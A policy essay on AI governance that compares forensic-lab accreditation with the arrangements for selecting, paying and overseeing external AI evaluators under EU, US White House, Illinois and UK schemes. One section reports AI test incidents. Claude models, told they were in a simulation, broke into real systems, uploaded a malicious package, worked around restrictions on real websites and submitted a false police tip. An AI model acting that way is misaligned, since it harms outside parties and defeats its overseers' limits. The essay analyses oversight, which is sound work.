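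Correcting a wrong result later would depend on keeping the model as well as the transcripts. Once a company deletes a model, outsiders can reread the transcripts but cannot retest the model with better tools. Synlab's reviewers were similarly limited, because they could study the data but could not retest a destroyed blood sample. Model files do not degrade like blood, so AI evaluation could do better than toxicology in this respect.

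### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

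The misconfiguration was a procedural slip, the kind of failure accreditation handles best. Several duties in the forensic Code would have been relevant if a similar code had applied to these tests.

| Duty | What it would have required | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Asking what a model could do if it reached the internet | A reason to build in a second barrier |
| Validation | Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine | Detection of any open connection before the test |
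| Control of changes | Repeating that check whenever the set-up changed | Detection of faults introduced later |
| Nonconforming work | Stopping, finding the cause and checking earlier tests | Fewer repeated incidents |
| Prompt reporting | Telling a regulator as soon as Anthropic confirmed a fault | Earlier warning for victims and other evaluators |

A connection check before every run would probably have prevented these incidents if it covered every route out of the test environment. An annual assessment probably would not have, because an assessor sees only a few set-ups and a technician can change one the next day. An assessor would mainly help by making sure that the evaluator has a connection check and uses it.

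ISO/IEC 17025 might not be enough to protect people outside the test, because it mainly concerns valid results. A model could break into a stranger's server during one part of a test and still get a correct score on the rest. The forensic Code requires separate networks for forensic work, but chiefly to protect evidence and trials. A code for AI evaluators would need an explicit duty to protect people outside the test. It would also need live monitoring and a way to stop a run, because checking the network doesn't change how recklessly a model behaves.

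The incidents in Anthropic's next disclosure are harder to address with these duties. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Checking for accidental connections would not have helped where the evaluators meant Claude to have access. A risk assessment might have led them to use copies of websites instead, though this would have made the evaluations somewhat less realistic.

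A duty to report promptly would have been more useful. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, but later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A reporting duty helps only after someone notices the problem, so Anthropic would also have needed better monitoring.

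These disclosures include tests that Anthropic ran itself. Accrediting METR, SecureBio and other third-party evaluators would not have covered those tests, even though a company's own staff can connect a dangerous model to the internet as easily as an outsider can. The forensic Code does not have this gap because it also applies to police forces' own laboratories.

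## Who would choose, pay and bind AI evaluators

A forensic laboratory's report goes to a criminal court. If the laboratory does not meet the Code, the report must say so, and the defence can use this to challenge the evidence. Such challenges have been rare, but the court is independent of the laboratory and its customer, and it still decides how much weight to give the report and could reject it. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually goes to the company that built the model and decides whether to release it.

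### Who could refuse an unqualified evaluator's report

An AI company has little reason to refuse a weak report that supports a release, but its customers have more. Desai argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed the system, whether the assessors had the right expertise and what they left out. Police forces needed the same information about digital forensics suppliers, but many bought without checking. A government department could do better by writing these requirements into all its contracts.

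Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, warns them that AI audit findings may become evidence in investigations, enforcement or litigation. It also suggests they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. If an audit did reach court, opposing lawyers could question the evaluator's competence much as they would a forensic expert's. But this would probably happen after the model had done harm, whereas a criminal court sees forensic evidence before it reaches a verdict.

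The remaining option is regulators, who can refuse to accept a report while there is still time to test the model again. The EU has come closest to giving a regulator this role.

### The EU's scoring proposal

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the risks. It does not require them to use outsiders for any of this. Companies can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply, and those that sign it agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models, unless the model is about as safe as a suitable existing one or the company has searched and failed to find a qualified evaluator.

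Because a company is excused if its search for a qualified evaluator fails, the definition of "qualified" matters a great deal. A definition that is too loose would admit weak evaluators, and one that is too strict would let a company honestly report that it found nobody. If only accredited evaluators counted, every company would be excused until at least one evaluator had gained accreditation.

The AI Office is now working on a definition. In June 2026 it gave experts nine days to apply for a workshop on the subject, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Nineteen organisations attended on 15 July, and the Office proposed a way to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October,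 gives the main criteria. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and the skills to assess systemic risk, and the AI company should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. Participants were broadly positive but asked for clarification and suggested how to score financial and managerial independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

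It chose the participants partly for their experience evaluating these models, so some of the organisations it may later score helped shape the criteria. That is hard to avoid in such a small field, and UKAS has a similar problem when it recruits forensic assessors from practitioners.

A score can give more information than a pass, but only if the Office scores competence and independence separately. Suppose one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for competence and 3 for independence, and another gets 6 for each. Both total 12, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell a skilled evaluator that depends on the company from a moderately good one that doesn't. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent this. The Office would also need to watch evaluators at work, because some of the worst faults UKAS found in forensic units, such as an examiner starting up a seized computer by mistake, would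 not appear on an application form.

The Office's main advantage is that it is already responsible for assessing whether companies comply with the Act. It could give little weight to a report from an evaluator with a poor score and ask the company for better evidence. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The workshop did not cover these experts' qualifications, so the regulator's testers and the companies' testers may have to meet different requirements.

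### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and that stop them from hacking into systems.
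- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Under this arrangement, the outside auditor checks the company's controls and does not have to test the model, so it could approve the controls after reading documents and interviewing staff. The board committee could refuse a poor report, but nobody outside the company could. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

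The accord set no deadlines, but Stan reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

The company therefore has to hire the auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. An early start could be useful if the auditor comments on the draft standards, but the auditor might then have to judge controls it had helped to design. Desai gives this as an example of a relationship that should cast doubt on an evaluator's objectivity. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, so a company could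 meet the December deadline by signing a narrow contract with any consultancy that calls itself independent.

### What Illinois asks of auditors

Illinois made outside audits compulsory with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the state House without opposition and the Senate by 52 votes to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but neither requires an annual independent audit.

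The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A model trained with less is not covered, however capable it is. From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure.

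The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in these models' safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but there is much less agreement about how to audit AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The audit provisions do not mention accreditation or require any state body to approve auditors. In practice, the company decides whether its auditor is competent, and a dispute would arise only if the state later took action.

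The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, not whether the model has dangerous capabilities. The company sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so one with lax thresholds could follow them carefully and pass, just as a forensic laboratory could validate a poor tool by choosing a low recovery rate. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. But the competence requirement applies only to the auditor, so an evaluator that tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon needs no stated qualification.

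Another part of the Act could make evaluators' competence matter more. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but they have a defence if a statement was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that called its model safe because of a report by an evaluator it knew to be incompetent might struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. The Act provides for civil penalties but does not let members of the public sue, so the state would have to bring the case.

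On paper, the auditor has good access. It may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may require it to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it where it safely can.

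The company makes the redactions, and the state receives the redacted version too. The Act's audit provisions do not entitle the state to an unredacted report, which is a serious weakness. Its drafters evidently thought the state might hold one, because the Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. A forensic laboratory in England has to sign a waiver that lets UKAS pass relevant information to the Regulator. Illinois could adopt a similar waiver and still protect trade secrets from the public.

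### The UK roadmap and the existing standards

The UK government has concentrated on building the AI assurance profession. According to UKAS's summary, the government's Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap, published on 3 September 2025, promises clearer standards for practitioners' skills, wider sharing of information and a fund for new ideas in assurance. The government sees independent assurance as a way to raise public and business confidence in AI and as an industry worth growing. UKAS values the British market at £1 billion.

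Starting with skills makes sense, since an accreditation body needs competent assessors and some agreement about good practice. Sommer's register of forensic experts was voluntary, had to support itself and closed, which is a reason to worry about the funding of any professional scheme. The aims of growth and quality could also conflict. The digital forensics market was growing too, and careful companies lost work to cheaper ones.

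The accreditation that exists for AI so far covers bodies that certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Neither this accreditation nor ISO/IEC 42006, the published standard for those bodies, checks whether anyone can evaluate a model. By September 2025, 12 certification bodies had applied to UKAS in addition to the first seven, and UKAS assessors were observing certification bodies at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

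A draft standard, ISO/IEC 42007, would extend conformity assessment from companies' management systems to AI systems themselves. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, is leading its development and expects publication in late 2027. The standard will guide people who design assessment schemes, which are the rules that set what an assessor examines, against which requirements and how often. It should help them allow for the peculiarities of AI, but it is a "high-level framework", and a specialist body would still have to define adequate elicitation for a cyber test. Publication would also come only weeks before the first Illinois audits.

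Private schemes are moving faster. Desai describes one that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certification called AIUC-1, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing suits the pace of AI better than the four-year cycle UKAS uses for forensic laboratories. But the scheme is for businesses that sell or use AI agents, and passing it would be little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

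### Who selects, pays, redacts and dismisses

Many police forces examine phones in their own units. The force chooses the unit, pays for it and manages its staff, and its detectives may be hoping for evidence against a suspect. ISO/IEC 17025 does not require a laboratory to be separate from the organisation it serves, but the laboratory must identify risks to its impartiality, including those from ownership, management and funding, and show how it removes or reduces them.

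| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who may redact | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police force's own laboratory | The force | The force | Nobody, on commercial grounds | The force |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody; METR takes no payment | Anthropic, within narrow limits | Anthropic |
| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company | Not specified | The AI company |
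| Illinois audit | The AI company | The AI company, whatever the result | The AI company, on listed grounds | The AI company, by hiring another auditor |

An AI company has about as much control over its evaluators as a police force has over its laboratory. The main difference is that a defence expert may obtain the laboratory's validation documents, whereas no opposing expert has a right to see what an AI company redacts. That access makes the laboratory's lack of independence more tolerable. A scheme that copied the forensic rules on impartiality but not those on disclosure would omit the stronger safeguard.

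### What impartiality clauses can and cannot cure

An impartiality clause works best against conflicts that show up in documents. An assessor can check whether an evaluator owns shares in a client, advised on the controls it is now judging, or lets its sales staff approve reports. Illinois has two rules that are simple and fairly easy to enforce. A company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make any payment depend on the audit's result.

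Such rules do much less to stop the hope of future work from influencing auditors. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 a year and could keep the client for another five years, worth $2.5 million (all the figures are invented). An unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client at the end of this year from 10% to 40%. This year's fee is the same whatever the auditor finds, so the payment complies with the Illinois rule. But the unfavourable report costs the auditor 30% of $2.5 million, or $750,000, in expected income, which is more than this year's fee.

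METR takes no fees, but it could lose access to Anthropic's models and records, much as a paid evaluator could lose a client. METR's own policies could not remove that risk.

Evaluators would be more independent if companies had less control over hiring and dismissing them. A company could appoint its evaluator for a fixed term of several years and give up the right to end the contract early without publishing its reasons. American listed companies already have to disclose when they change financial auditors and whether the two sides had disagreed about the accounts. Paying evaluators from a common fund, or having an outside body assign them, as in the American clearinghouse proposal, would make them less dependent still. However, a long contract would protect incompetent evaluators as well as those willing to criticize the company, and a body that assigns evaluators would have to know which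 of them can do the work.

Rules about money can't address every influence on evaluators. Evaluators and AI company staff often know one another, have similar training and may one day want to move into each other's jobs. They may also share an assumption about what models can't do. But an evaluator whose reputation depends on finding dangers has a reason to exaggerate them. Declarations of interest help readers notice these ties, but a second evaluator with different habits and equal access is more likely to catch the resulting mistakes.

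### A voluntary scheme, a legal condition or a regulator

A voluntary scheme could start soonest, but the forensic record on voluntary standards is mixed. Uptake was slow in digital forensics, where about a quarter of the law enforcement bodies that needed accreditation had any six years after the Regulator announced that it would become compulsory. DNA laboratories, however, had largely complied before the Code gained legal force. METR, SecureBio and Irregular are specialist organisations, more like DNA laboratories than scattered police units, so they might well join a voluntary scheme if one suited their work. General consultancies and AI companies' internal test teams have less reason to join.

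Requiring accreditation by law would give them a reason. A legislature could, for example, let companies rely only on accredited evaluators when they report on a model's risks. But the field might not be able to meet the deadline. Digital forensic units took an average of 19 months to gain accreditation after applying. At that pace, an auditor would have needed to apply by June 2026 to be ready for the first Illinois audits in January 2028, but the governor did not sign the law until July. There was also no suitable scheme to apply to. Illinois was therefore right not to require accreditation at the start, but it could have set a later date for it.

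A statutory regulator would have the most power and would probably take longest to create. In England and Wales, the Regulator's post was created in 2007 but did not receive the last of its legal powers until 2023, 16 years later. Two years after that, most work on storage devices still did not comply, and the Regulator had issued no compliance notices. An AI regulator need not take as long, especially where a body such as the AI Office already exists, because the forensic delay came largely from governments that agreed a law was needed but did not find time to pass one. But AI capabilities now change within months, so even a much faster process could leave several generations of models without proper outside scrutiny.

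A legislature could adopt these options in sequence, beginning by requiring a declaration with every outside evaluation a company cites. The evaluator would state who selected and paid it, what access it had, who redacted the report and whether anyone had assessed its competence for that kind of test. This requirement could start before any accreditation body exists. The declarations would be weak, as the forensic ones have been, unless a regulator could reject the report or order another evaluation.

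Compulsory accreditation could come later, starting with routine tests that have clear technical requirements. Experience in forensics suggests announcing the legal date early, because many small firms waited for the law before they started. It also suggests first checking that the requirements suit the work, because the original crime-scene rules did not. If a legislature wanted accredited evaluators by January 2030, an applicant that took 19 months, the forensic average, would have to apply by June 2028. Someone would have to write the technical requirements before then.
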